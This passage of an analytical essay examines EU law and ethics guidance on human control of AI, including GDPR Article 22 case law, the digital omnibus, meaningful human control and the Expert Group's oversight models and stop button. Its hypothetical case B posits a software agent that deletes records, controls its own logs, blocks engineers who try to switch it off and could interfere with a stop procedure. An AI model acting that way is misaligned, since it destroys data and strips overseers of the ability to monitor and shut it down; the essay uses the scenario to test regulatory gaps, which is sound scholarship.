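The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it when establishing, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. The judges gave "decision" a broad meaning, partly to prevent a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted, the agency could withhold the logic of the score because it had not made the decision, and the bank generally could not explain a score it had not calculated. The Court left the Wiesbaden judges to determine whether German law validly authorised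 the scoring under Article 22's exception for decisions that a law permits.

The result in case A depends on who makes the score and how the bank uses it. If the bank runs its own scoring system and sends refusals automatically, it has plainly made a solely automated decision, and *SCHUFA* adds little. The bank needs one of the three grounds and must provide the safeguards. If the bank buys the score from an agency and refuses nearly everyone below the threshold, the agency's score is itself a decision under Article 22, even if a bank employee signs the letters. The agency needs its own ground, which may be difficult to find because it usually has no contract with the applicant.

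A bank that considers the score alongside income, savings and an interview has a stronger argument that it does not draw strongly on the score. The Court set no percentage, so lenders that combine a score with other evidence still face uncertainty. But the judgment moved attention from who formally issues the refusal to what determines it. Greene's narrower reading of principle 16 would require a similar inquiry.

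A second credit case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), concerned what an applicant can learn about an automated assessment. A mobile phone operator refused CK a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient. CK sought an explanation, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide meaningful information about the logic involved. A federal court found that the company had not done so. When the authorities in Vienna declined to enforce that ruling, CK went to court again.

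On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation would suffice. The Court suggested that a company might instead explain how far different personal data would have led to a different result. The woman in case A, for example, might learn that she would have passed the threshold if the record had not included two late payments.

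Companies cannot refuse such a request merely by invoking trade secrets. They must give the information they consider protected to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The judges connected this duty to Article 22 because people can express a view and contest a decision effectively only if they understand how it was made. The AI Act has since added a separate right to an explanation for certain high-risk systems.

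In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Schwemer and Koivisto doubt that human involvement under EU technology law always achieves much. They ask whether a person's presence under Article 22 creates accountability or is largely symbolic, and they criticise the assumption that people are safer simply because their flaws are familiar. A human reviewer may share the biases in the data, or have worse ones. The GDPR does not require the bank to show that its reviewers make fewer mistakes than its system.

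The objection is strongest against someone who must watch a long stream of automated decisions. A reviewer who responds to a complaint already knows which file needs attention, and the applicant may supply facts that the system did not have, for instance that the late payments belonged to someone with the same name. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* improves her chances of finding such an error. A competent reviewer may still look at everything and refuse the loan again. Such a review also does not help applicants who never complain, many of whom may not know that they can.

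### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the GDPR as part of the digital omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The AI part of the package has become law and postponed the high-risk duties in the AI Act. The data protection part had not become law by early December 2026, so Article 22 was unchanged.

The Commission wanted to replace the right not to be subject to an automated decision with a statement that such a decision is allowed only where one of the three grounds applies. The grounds would stay largely the same. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights organisations, objected that the proposal moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. On a strict reading, "allowed only where" still prohibits everything else. But the opening sentence would no longer give the person a right, and a court might draw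 conclusions from the removal.

Several member state governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, had asked for a text that preserved both the prohibition and its character as a right, according to the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April. The amendment did not change in the next round, according to the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note from June. Later that month, the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) again included the right, the three exceptions, and the safeguards of human intervention, stating one's view and contesting the decision.

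A less visible change remained in recital 38 of the June draft, part of the introductory text that courts use to interpret a law. The recital deals with when an automated decision is necessary for a contract. The fact that a human could also make the decision would not stop a company from automating it. If several automated methods worked equally well, the company should choose the least intrusive one.

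This could matter more to the bank in case A than the dispute over the word "right". Under the Working Party's narrow reading, the bank has to consider whether a less intrusive method, possibly a human assessment, would work. Recital 38, by contrast, compares automated methods with each other. A small bank with enough staff to read every application could therefore automate its refusals more confidently than it can now. The applicant would still have her safeguards after the refusal, but the law would do less to limit the bank's original choice to delegate.

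The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's report on the agreement, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, covers personal data, AI training and cookies but mentions no change to Article 22. The June draft therefore probably shows what the governments want, although they may have adjusted it since. Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl (2026) expected in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Parliament could still support the Commission's version, the Council's or neither.

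### The person decided about, and case B

Article 22 and principle 16 give the decisive role to different people. Under principle 16, the bank's managers exercise human control when they choose to automate lending. Under Article 22, that choice needs justification, and the applicant can demand that someone reconsider the result. She has no say in whether the bank buys the system, except where the bank relies on her consent. The article comes closest to principle 16 in that case, because she also helps to choose whether a machine should decide.

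The article still limits delegation somewhat. The bank needs a legal ground before it automates, and it must keep people who can change a decision afterwards. A rule about individual rights therefore gives some protection against passive loss of control. The protection is modest, since a handful of reviewers could satisfy the article while the bank depended on the system for everything else.

In case B, most of the software agent's work falls outside Article 22 because it involves no decision about a person. The number of actions and their combined effect on the company do not affect whether the article applies.

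The agent's authority over accounts is the main exception. If it closes a customer's account for suspected fraud, or locks out a freelance engineer who then loses her income, the effect may be significant enough for Article 22 to apply. The Uber case shows that courts can treat the loss of an account as that significant. The company would then need a ground for the automated decision, and the engineer could demand human intervention. She could use that right to get her access back, but not to make the company reduce the agent's powers. The right also helps her only if somebody at the company can still overrule the agent.

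Suppose instead that the agent deletes the only copy of the customer records. Thousands of people might suffer, yet the deletion is not a decision about any of them. The GDPR would treat it as a personal data breach. Under its security rules, the company must take suitable protective measures in advance and report a breach that poses a risk to people to the authority, normally within 72 hours. The Council of the EU's June draft would require reports only for breaches likely to cause a high risk and extend the deadline to 96 hours. The security rules could give the company a reason to restrict the agent's access or keep separate backups, but only to protect personal data. If the agent destroyed software that contained no personal data, or began to resist being switched off, neither those rules nor Article 22 would require anyone to stop it.

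## Human dignity and autonomy in the European ethics advice of 2018

Article 22 protects people against solely automated decisions but does not explain what is wrong with such a decision when it is correct. In March 2018 the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies offered an explanation based on human dignity. Its statement also took up the Asilomar idea of choosing how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems, and treated that choice as part of human freedom. According to TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the group's sole rapporteur was Jeroen van den Hoven, a Delft professor of ethics and technology who had also worked on human control of weapons.

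### Autonomy as something only people have

The statement puts the word "autonomous" in quotation marks, even in its title. Engineers call a system autonomous if it works without human direction. The ethics group pointed out that in philosophy, autonomy is the capacity of persons to set their own standards and choose their own goals. In that sense no machine is autonomous, however sophisticated, and none can have the moral standing of a person. The group concluded that people must decide which values technology serves and which final goals are worth pursuing, and that they cannot shift moral responsibility to a machine, whether that means taking the blame, giving an account or paying damages.

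The statement ends with nine principles. The one on autonomy refers to choosing "whether, when and how to delegate decisions and actions", which closely follows Asilomar principle 16. The group did not credit Asilomar for the phrase, but it had named the Asilomar list three pages earlier, and the wording is so similar that coincidence is unlikely.

The added word "actions" covers the restarts and code changes in case B, the software agent. The added "when" suggests a choice that people make more than once. The group also gave a reason for the principle, while the Asilomar list gives none. It argued that technology must not impair people's freedom to set their own standards and live by them, so people need control over these systems and knowledge about them. Unless systems are transparent and predictable, users cannot intervene or terminate them when they think morality requires it.

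In case A, the refused loan, the user is the bank. The principle of dignity helps the applicant more. Under it, there should be limits on how algorithms classify people, especially without their knowledge, and people should know whether they are dealing with a machine. Under a separate principle on democracy, the key decisions about regulating AI should come from public debate. The group thus specified more clearly than the Asilomar participants who the "humans" are, by giving the freedom to individuals and the making of rules to citizens together.

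The statement has no counterpart to the longer-term Asilomar principles, and none of its nine principles concerns systems that improve themselves or escape control. It mentions a Google AI system that allegedly builds AI better and faster than people can, but only to illustrate how hard such systems are to understand. Its safety principle covers harm to users and surroundings, reliability (for instance against hacking) and emotional safety, with strict tests before release.

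### Meaningful human control and its origin in weapons

To connect control with responsibility, the group borrowed the term "meaningful human control" from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, trace the term's prominence to Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that began circulating papers on the subject in 2013. Its campaigners held that machines should not apply force without any human control. They also thought that some forms of human control were inadequate, as when a soldier presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target.

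Many governments preferred the term "meaningful human control" to a ban on autonomous weapons because it left room for some automation, people without technical training could understand it, and diplomats did not have to define "autonomy" first. The ethics group wrote that a majority of states in the United Nations weapons talks had endorsed the principle. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, are more guarded, citing a Human Rights Watch overview that found broad agreement on keeping some human control but noted that not all states embraced the concept. Nine states had called for a pre-emptive ban by November 2015. In 2025, *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* still described the concept as relatively vague and contested in law.

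The ethics group offered no test for when control is meaningful, although its rapporteur had published one nine days earlier. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two necessary conditions, which they call tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Their example of a failure is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was responding to the snow in the background of most wolf pictures, so it failed when shown a husky in the snow.

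Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand what it is able to do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to understand that others may justifiably hold them to account. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving, where a driver may be too drunk to be responsible at the moment of the crash, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving.

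Neither condition requires a person to decide each case. Involving a person is also not enough, since that person may lack information or be able to influence only the least important parts of the process. A bank could therefore have meaningful control over fully automated refusals if the system responds to the right reasons and someone who understands it answers for the results. The bank could lack that control even if an employee signs every refusal, if the employee doesn't understand the score. Article 22 classifies these cases in almost the reverse way, because it always covers a fully automated refusal.

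The two conditions also apply to case B. If the company decides that security now matters more than costs and the agent keeps cutting costs, tracking has failed. If nobody on the staff understands the agent after two years, tracing has failed. The account therefore covers both active and passive loss of control, and it applies even if nobody is the subject of a decision. However, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful control may pursue bad goals.

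Linking human control to responsibility can also work against the person nearest to the machine. The ethics group asked whether people would end up as moral "crumple zones", inserted only to absorb liability. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, when neither the automated system nor the operator braked in time. According to Abbink and colleagues, the court found only the operator liable, though the US transport safety board named the company's weak safety culture as a key cause. The operator's liability hardly shows that she had meaningful control.

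### AI4People and the power to decide whether to decide

Eight months after the European statement, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, tried to bring order to the growing number of principles. AI4People was a European initiative with a committee of 12 experts, whose chair was the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi. They compared six documents:

- the Asilomar principles
- the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI
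- the general principles of the engineering association IEEE
- the European ethics statement
- five principles from a committee of the UK House of Lords
- the tenets of the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies, academics and civil society groups

The committee sorted the 47 principles in these documents under the four principles of bioethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. It added a fifth, explicability, which covers both how a system works and who is responsible for it. The Expert Group soon drew on this framework for its own guidelines.

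Floridi and colleagues placed Asilomar's Principle 16, on human control, under autonomy. They placed the Asilomar warnings about self-improving systems, an arms race and the upper limits of AI capabilities under non-maleficence, alongside privacy. A reader who looks up autonomy to learn about human control will therefore not find these warnings there.

In medicine, autonomy means that patients may decide about their own treatment, and they usually lose it involuntarily, when illness takes away their capacity to decide. With AI, people willingly give up some of their decisions, so Floridi and colleagues describe autonomy as a balance between the decisions people keep and those they delegate. They found the principle in four of the six documents and thought that these expressed a similar sentiment, but the documents differ more than that suggests. The House of Lords committee wanted nobody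 ever to give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people, which limits what humans may choose, whereas Asilomar principle 16 leaves the choice to them. Beside principle 16, Floridi and colleagues quote a European sentence about the freedom to set one's own standards. They leave out the European sentence about delegation, which is much closer to the principle.

Floridi and colleagues took from these texts the idea of "meta-autonomy", or a "decide-to-delegate" model. People should always keep the power to choose which decisions to make themselves. They may delegate a decision for a strong enough reason, such as better results, but they should be able to take it back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot. Floridi and colleagues want the autonomy of machines to be "intrinsically reversible". On their view, then, an irrevocable delegation is not a valid exercise of autonomy,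 a point that Asilomar principle 16 leaves open.

They also wrote, less strictly, that delegation should remain overridable "in principle". The company in case B can in principle switch off its agent on any day, even if no one on the staff could then run the servers. But the autopilot example works only because the pilot still knows how to fly, which suggests that a merely theoretical power would not satisfy them. Elsewhere in the paper they warn that people may lose skills in medical diagnosis and aviation, which would leave society vulnerable when an AI system failed or came under attack. If people delegate the wrong tasks, they may also become less able to monitor systems and correct errors, and the harms may accumulate and become entrenched, which is very close to passive loss of control.

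Floridi and colleagues made 20 recommendations. One was to assess, with public participation, which tasks people should not delegate to AI at all. Another was to create a process of redress, possibly with an AI ombudsperson. Both would help the applicant in case A, who gains little from meta-autonomy alone because the bank decides whether to delegate the scoring. Floridi and colleagues acknowledge that people do not have equal power to make such decisions.

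### The argument from dignity

The ethics group made its argument from dignity in a few paragraphs and did not number the steps. They can be set out like this:

1. Every human being has dignity, an inherent worth that others must respect.
2. Autonomy, the capacity to choose one's own standards and goals, is an important part of that dignity.
3. No machine has this capacity, so nobody can shift moral responsibility for a decision to a machine.
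4. To let machines manage people in the way one manages objects or data is to fail to respect their dignity.
5. Meaningful human intervention and participation must therefore be possible in matters that concern human beings.

Few people deny that human beings have dignity, although they disagree about where it comes from. The claim about machines is more open to dispute now that AI agents pursue goals and adapt to their surroundings. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), grants that many systems are agents in this modest sense but denies that they can take up moral responsibility, since they lack self-consciousness and do not share human vulnerability. She adds that even if a future system could, people would still have to ask whether they should hand their duties towards one another to an agent outside those relationships.

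The comparison with objects is harder to defend. A clerk who adds up points from a printed table and refuses everyone below 50 treats applicants no more personally than software does. Susienka's objection to statistical judgement is that a person deserves a judgement about her own case, not a report on people who resemble her in some respects. That objection applies to the clerk as well. If it is sound, the wrong lies in how the bank reaches the decision, and replacing the machine with a person would not necessarily remove it.

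The conclusion requires only that human intervention be "possible", not that a person make every decision. A bank that automates its refusals but gives each applicant a real review on request could satisfy it. A defender of dignity needs a further premise to show that a human being must make some decisions from the start, rather than only review them.

### A human decision or a fair and contestable one

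Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that any such premise holds in general. He considers accuracy, the interests of the person affected, the quality of the reasoning and wider effects on society, and finds that none justifies a general right to a human decision. He would replace it with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that takes account of due process, privacy and equality. His subject is decisions by American public authorities, but the argument also applies to a bank.

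One of Huq's examples is Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when a conscientious official looked into it. But a preference for human judgement can also harm people. Under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes, and the human method that replaced it found them at a far lower rate. Huq also questions whether people feel more respected by a human decision-maker. A rushed official may dislike the applicant, and she has to expose her failings to a powerful stranger, which an impersonal system might spare her.

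A correct result is sometimes only part of what one person owes another. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, compares cancer diagnosis with criminal sentencing. A patient may want only the most accurate diagnosis, whoever or whatever produces it. If a robot judge sends a defendant to prison, the defendant loses something even if the sentence is less biased than a human judge's would have been. The machine is not a fellow citizen under the same laws, and nobody can hold it accountable as they can a human judge.

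Susienka goes further and argues that people are entitled to "recognition respect", the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect owed to anyone simply as a moral agent. When a decision will change someone's life, a human has to endorse it for that individual, aware of what it will mean for her. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. An AI system cannot do this, so that respect is missing even if human experts would agree with every result.

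This is persuasive for a life sentence but much less so for a loan. Susienka deals mainly with judges, doctors and citizens, who already have duties to the people concerned. A loan officer who has never met the applicant owes her honesty and fair treatment, but it is doubtful that he must also feel the weight of the refusal. Predicting repayment is also closer to a diagnosis than to a sentence. The bank does make a moral choice when it decides how many reliable borrowers to turn away to avoid a few bad ones. Its managers should make that choice themselves, but they can make it once for all applicants.

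A person is needed when the applicant objects. Suppose she missed two payments while she was in hospital, and the system has no variable for illness. Somebody then has to judge whether the illness should count, and a more accurate prediction would not settle that. Even Huq would keep machines away from decisions that involve ethical or otherwise morally charged judgements. So in case A, the two sides could probably both accept an automated score together with a human review for reasons the system was not built to weigh. They would disagree more about bail. Huq counts the predictive part of bail decisions among the tasks machines could take on, while Tasioulas objects to treating bail as a prediction when the gravity of the offence and the effect on the accused person's dependants also matter.

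Solove and Matsumi (2024) concede that human review is often poor, but they maintain that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle. Poor review is a reason to improve it or to automate less, but it does not make an automated refusal without review any more respectful.

### Where nobody is being judged

The ethics group distinguished managing people from managing objects or data, and from "the automation of production", which it treated as acceptable. Under this distinction, most of the agent's work in case B is acceptable. Dignity becomes a concern when the agent closes a customer's account or locks out an engineer, which is roughly where Article 22 applies too.

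The statement does use a wider phrase, requiring that human intervention be possible in matters that concern human beings "and their environment". If "environment" includes the technical systems that people depend on, the requirement covers case B. But the phrase is too brief to support a rule that would then cover almost every machine, and the group went straight on to discuss decisions about people.

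Susienka gives a better reply. She argues that handing over serious moral decisions also harms the dignity of the people who do so, because they stop exercising judgement and lose their sense of responsibility for their society. She draws on the philosopher John Dewey, who thought democracies start to break down when citizens feel that their input does not matter. Tasioulas similarly sees taking part in self-government as essential to civic dignity, and work as one of the main ways people build a good life.

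Her argument fits a government that lets AI systems run its services until no official can explain or change them. It applies only weakly to a single company that does the same with its shopping site. The company's engineers may miss the work and lose their skills, but people have long handed routine technical tasks to machines without any loss of dignity. The harm would be greater if thousands of companies did this and hardly anyone could still maintain the systems that society runs on. Dignity can therefore be a reason to resist passive loss of control, mainly when dependence on AI becomes widespread or reaches public institutions.

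The principle of human dignity is much less useful against active loss of control. If an agent deletes the logs and blocks the engineers who try to switch it off, the main problem is the damage it may do, which would be just as serious if the agent had never made a decision about a person. The group's principle of autonomy fits this situation better because it is not limited to decisions about people, but the statement does not explain how users could terminate a system that manages the access rights.

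## Human oversight in the EU expert guidelines of 2018 and 2019

The Expert Group had a more practical task than the European ethics group. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, described this task as bringing ethical principles "to the ground", for instance by telling developers which steps would protect human autonomy. Between the draft of December 2018 and the final guidelines of April 2019, the group rewrote the part on human oversight and reduced the part on systems that might escape human control to one short paragraph.

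### From two requirements to one

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence listed ten requirements in its draft, in alphabetical order to stress that all were equally important. The draft dealt with the independence of machines under "Governance of AI Autonomy (Human oversight)" and with the freedom of people under a separate requirement, "Respect for (& Enhancement of) Human Autonomy".

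Under the requirement on AI autonomy, an organisation that gives a system more freedom to act should, other things being equal, test it more extensively and govern it more strictly. A footnote sorted systems into five levels of autonomy. At the fourth, "operational autonomy", a system receives goals and sets its own actions or plans, much like the software agent in case B. The group held developers responsible for how systems behave at the two lowest levels. It named nobody as responsible at the fourth, where the company and the developer in case B would be most likely to blame each other.

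Much of this requirement was closer to case A, the refused loan. The group considered oversight especially relevant where AI suggests or makes decisions about individuals or communities, and wanted humans to intervene more or earlier where the effect on society was greater. It also wanted people at work to be free not to follow a system's recommendation, which would protect a bank employee who disagrees with a score.

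On human autonomy, the group wrote mainly about consumers. It observed that people were "increasingly willing and expected to delegate decisions and actions to machines", such as search engines, navigation systems and virtual coaches. It said these systems should serve the user's preferences and not manipulate them.

The draft's chapter on principles went further and gave consumers and users a right to decide whether to be subject to direct or indirect AI decisions, as well as rights to know about such systems, opt out and withdraw. In case A, the applicant could have refused to let the bank score her at all, even if an employee made the final decision. Asilomar principle 16 leaves that choice to the bank's managers, and Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply once an employee has a real influence on the result. A footnote added a right for workers to decide, individually and collectively,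 how AI systems operate where they work.

In the final guidelines, "Human agency and oversight" is a single requirement, with parts on fundamental rights, human agency and human oversight. If a system could harm fundamental rights, an organisation should assess that risk before developing the system. Under human agency, the Expert Group called the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision key to users' autonomy and cited Article 22 of the GDPR, which already provided that right. The guidelines no longer include the broad right to refuse AI decisions. Elsewhere they keep an option to deal with a human instead of a machine, but only where fundamental rights require it.

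Smuha gives two reasons for the closer tie to law. Fundamental rights gave 52 people from companies, universities, trade unions and civil society common ground. Many commenters had complained that the draft mixed up law and ethics, so a small legal task force went through the text to separate them. Access Now, a digital rights organisation with a member in the group, still thought that too much focus on ethics would distract from the goal of enforceable laws.

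The group wanted oversight to keep AI systems from undermining human autonomy or causing other adverse effects, and not only in decisions about individuals. Those effects would include the loss of a company's customer records.

The final version also requires more testing and stricter governance as people become less able to oversee a system, whereas the draft required them as the system became more autonomous. The difference would matter in case B after two years. If the engineers have forgotten how their own software works, the company can oversee the agent less well, even though the agent is no more autonomous than on its first day. Under the final rule, the company should then test and govern it more strictly. In principle, this is a better safeguard against passive loss of control, but by then the company may have nobody left who could do the testing.

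Some respondents wanted stronger language. The European Humanist Federation, in its *Stakeholders' Consultation on Draft AI Ethics Guidelines*, asked the group to add "human supremacy over AI decision-making" to the principle of autonomy. Humans would keep control, for example, when lives were in danger or when a moral dilemma could not be expressed in numbers. The final principle of autonomy calls for human oversight, but only over work processes in AI systems.

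### In the loop, on the loop and in command

The draft contains none of the three oversight models in the final guidelines. The European Commission names them on its summary page, and the final text defines them as follows:

- **Human-in-the-loop:** people can intervene in every decision cycle of the system.
- **Human-on-the-loop:** people can intervene during the system's design cycle and monitor its operation.
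- **Human-in-command:** people can oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide when and how to use it in any particular situation.

The Expert Group noted that human-in-the-loop oversight, meaning human intervention in every decision cycle, is in many cases neither possible nor desirable. A spam filter would be pointless if someone had to check each message, and a car would be dangerous if it had to wait for approval before braking. But the group gave no test for when such intervention is undesirable, beyond saying that the degree of oversight depends on the application and its risks. A bank could therefore claim that checking every refusal is undesirable because it is expensive.

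The definitions describe what people are able to do, whether or not they do it. A bank employee who can override every score but never does is therefore still in the loop. Under the data protection authorities' stricter test for Article 22, the bank's refusal of a loan can still count as a solely automated decision in this case.

The Expert Group's definition of human-on-the-loop has a different weakness, because it lets people intervene in the design cycle but mentions only monitoring once the system is running. An engineer who noticed a fault would have to wait for the next redesign unless another safeguard let her stop the system. In the debate on autonomous weapons, a person on the loop can normally override the machine while it is operating.

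Human-in-command comes closest to principle 16. The Expert Group explained that it can include deciding not to use an AI system in a particular situation, setting how much discretion people keep while using it, or making sure that they can override its decisions. It therefore covers both the "whether" and the "how" of the Asilomar principle. It also makes clearer that people have to keep deciding, since they choose when to use a system in particular situations, whereas principle 16 can be read as asking for a single choice at the start. The definition does not mention human-chosen objectives, but anyone who weighs a system's economic and ethical effects would presumably consider its objectives too.

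However, the final text joins the three models with "or", so a company could choose human-on-the-loop, monitor its system conscientiously and never again ask whether it should be using it. Another passage partly makes up for this. As Smuha points out, the guidelines tell organisations not to go ahead with a system in its current form if they can find no ethically acceptable trade-off between conflicting principles. This amounts to a duty, absent from Principle 16, to refuse in some cases.

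### The models applied to the two cases

Loan decisions are not urgent, so the bank in case A could easily keep a human in the loop. An employee would see every application and could change the result. With humans on the loop, analysts would check the scoring model before its launch and then watch the results. They might find that it refuses too many people who have recently moved to the country, and correct this in the next version. If one applicant's file contained another person's missed payments, they would probably not find out. She would need someone to review her file, because a single error hardly affects the overall figures.

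If the bank's managers are in command, they can decide not to use the score for people with short credit histories, let staff override it, or stop using it. The applicant has no part in these decisions. The "human" in command is someone in the organisation, as in the literal reading of principle 16, although the guidelines also call for a way to receive outside feedback on systems that may infringe fundamental rights.

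In case B, no person could intervene in each of the agent's thousands of daily steps. The company could still put a person in the loop for a few steps, such as deleting data or changing access rights. The Expert Group's draft suggested a similar fallback plan, in which a system that has problems would ask a human operator before continuing.

Engineers on the loop would set the agent's permissions and then read its logs. This works only while the logs are reliable, but the agent controls them.

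Under human-in-command, managers would decide which systems the agent may run and could withdraw it from all of them. The definition refers to an ability to decide, and a company that can no longer operate without its agent lacks that ability in practice. On this reading, human-in-command rules out extreme dependence, though the Expert Group did not say so explicitly.

The group probably did not have anything like case B in mind. The draft's assessment list is a set of questions for organisations to ask themselves, and the group addressed it mainly to teams whose systems affect the decisions of individuals or groups. It planned to adapt the list to medical diagnosis and treatment, autonomous driving, insurance premiums, and profiling and law enforcement. Setting insurance premiums is quite similar to scoring a loan applicant, but none of the four resembles running a company's servers. According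 to Smuha, the group also wanted to test the list on several use cases before publishing the final text, but the deadline made this impossible.

### The stop button

In the draft list, the group asked whether an organisation had planned a "stop button" for self-learning systems and for those that make decisions autonomously. It also asked whether people could take control at each stage, and who was responsible for verifying that the organisation could govern its systems properly. In the final list, the group asked whether there was a stop button or a procedure to abort an operation safely where needed, and whether this would abort the process entirely, abort it in part or hand control to a human.

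The bank can stop its scoring system fairly easily. Applications would then pile up until staff had read them, and the woman it has already refused would still need a review.

The further question is useful when applied to the agent in case B. Stopping everything at once might leave an update half installed or take the whole service down. A partial stop could prevent deletions while keeping the servers running. Handing control to a human would work only if somebody still knew how to run the servers.

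The list includes a question about whether a stop procedure exists, but none about whether the system could interfere with it. An agent that manages access rights could do so. Elsewhere in the draft, the group recommended a mechanism for fail-safe shutdown, mainly with outside attacks in mind. It also described fixed limits on a system's behaviour, with a separate process to monitor them. That process could protect the company in case B, provided the agent had no access to it.

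The stop-button question therefore covers a small part of active loss of control without mentioning superintelligence. But it depends on organisations assessing themselves honestly and competently. After a pilot that ran until December 2019, the Expert Group issued a revised list in July 2020. The European Commission describes the revised list as a self-assessment checklist too, so an organisation could still answer "yes" without having tested its stop procedure.

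### What happened to the longer-term concerns

The draft's first chapter ended with a list of critical concerns, which included secret identification of people, citizen scoring and autonomous weapons. The last item was "Potential longer-term concerns". It gave three examples:

- artificial consciousness, meaning AI systems with subjective experience
- artificial moral agents, which would reach their own moral judgements and act on them
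- artificial general intelligence (AGI) that improves itself repeatedly without supervision

A footnote warned that a self-improving AGI could develop a successor, possibly a more powerful one, which could do the same in turn. Even if the designers had carefully built in human values, the system's goals might change in the process, and people could then lose control of it.

The group thought these scenarios might be very unlikely but very harmful, and wanted to invest resources in reducing the uncertainty. It also admitted that the subsection had been "highly controversial" and that members disagreed about how concerning the examples were, so it asked the public for comments.

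In the final guidelines, the passage is one short paragraph among the examples at the end, after the assessment list. The group kept the reference to "black swans", very rare events with a large impact, and called for regular assessments. It dropped the call to invest resources and the explanation of how a self-improving system could lose its values. In a footnote, it wrote that some consider AGI, superintelligence and similar possibilities examples of long-term concerns, while many others think them unrealistic.

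Both versions assume that AI is still limited to particular domains and needs trained scientists and engineers to specify its targets precisely. That assumption no longer holds for general-purpose models. The agent in case B receives a broad goal and works out most of the targets itself. Regular assessments could have detected this change, but the guidelines do not assign them to anyone.

Neither version connects longer-term concerns with the requirement of human oversight. A developer who read only the part on oversight would find questions about stop buttons but nothing about systems whose goals change as they improve themselves. The Asilomar list similarly separates the two topics, but its principle on self-improving systems is stricter than the Expert Group's guidelines, which asked only for assessment.

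### How members explained the change

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, helped to write the passage on long-term risks. In *No red lines*, an article based on interviews with him and other members, Klöver and Fanta reported that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, who had chaired AI4People, had threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in the text. The article does not name a source for this and includes no reply from either of them. Its claim that only the footnote remained of the section is exaggerated, since the heading and a paragraph with little content also remain.

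Smuha confirms the dispute but does not mention a threat. Members discussed this point more than any other, and were still debating it in the last hour of their last meeting before they adopted the text. Most accepted that assessing long-term risks was important, but members disagreed about whether AGI and artificial moral agents were such risks. The public comments were just as divided. This account fits the final wording well, since the paragraph contains what members could agree on and the footnote records their disagreement. The group worked by consensus, and all members signed, although any of them could have written a dissenting opinion.

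Metzinger blamed industry for other losses. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had drafted "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. According to Klöver and Fanta, he said that the many industry representatives then pushed to have the term removed from the document. In Forschung & Lehre's *Geist aus der Flasche* (2021), he said that business representatives, above all, had stopped more serious ethical approaches early on.

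Industry pressure explains the cut to longer-term concerns much less well. The two members who reportedly threatened to leave over these concerns were academics, and Smuha wrote that opinions on AGI often did not divide along stakeholder lines. She had coordinated the group's work and Metzinger had lost several arguments in it, so both had an interest in how people saw it, but their accounts are compatible on this point. Researchers seem to have disagreed sincerely about whether AGI was realistic enough to belong in practical guidelines.

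The red lines also matter for delegation. A ban on citizen scoring, for example, would limit what humans may hand to a machine. The guidelines treat some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute, so Metzinger went too far when he complained that the final text no longer contained any non-negotiable principles. But somebody has to interpret dignity before it rules out a particular use, while a red line would name the use. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the result a compromise he was not proud of, but still the best text in the world on the subject.

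The European Humanist Federation, an outside critic of the draft, found the lack of agreement on critical concerns "highly alarming". Under the heading "Long term risks", it wrote mostly about more immediate harms: discrimination, commercial influence on medical decisions and autonomous weapons. It did not discuss self-improving systems.

### How much came from Asilomar

Some evidence suggests that the guidelines descend from the Asilomar principles. The Expert Group's draft took its five ethical principles from AI4People's survey, and a footnote in the draft lists the Asilomar principles first among the documents surveyed. Four of the people who wrote the survey, Raja Chatila, Dignum, Floridi and Francesca Rossi, were also members of the Expert Group. So was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute.

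A second link between the Asilomar principles and the Expert Group is the European ethics group's statement, which contains its own version of the Asilomar phrase about delegation. Smuha calls that statement the Expert Group's first theoretical input, and a representative of the ethics group presented it at the first meeting in June 2018. Smuha mentions the Asilomar principles only in a footnote, as one of several similar efforts.

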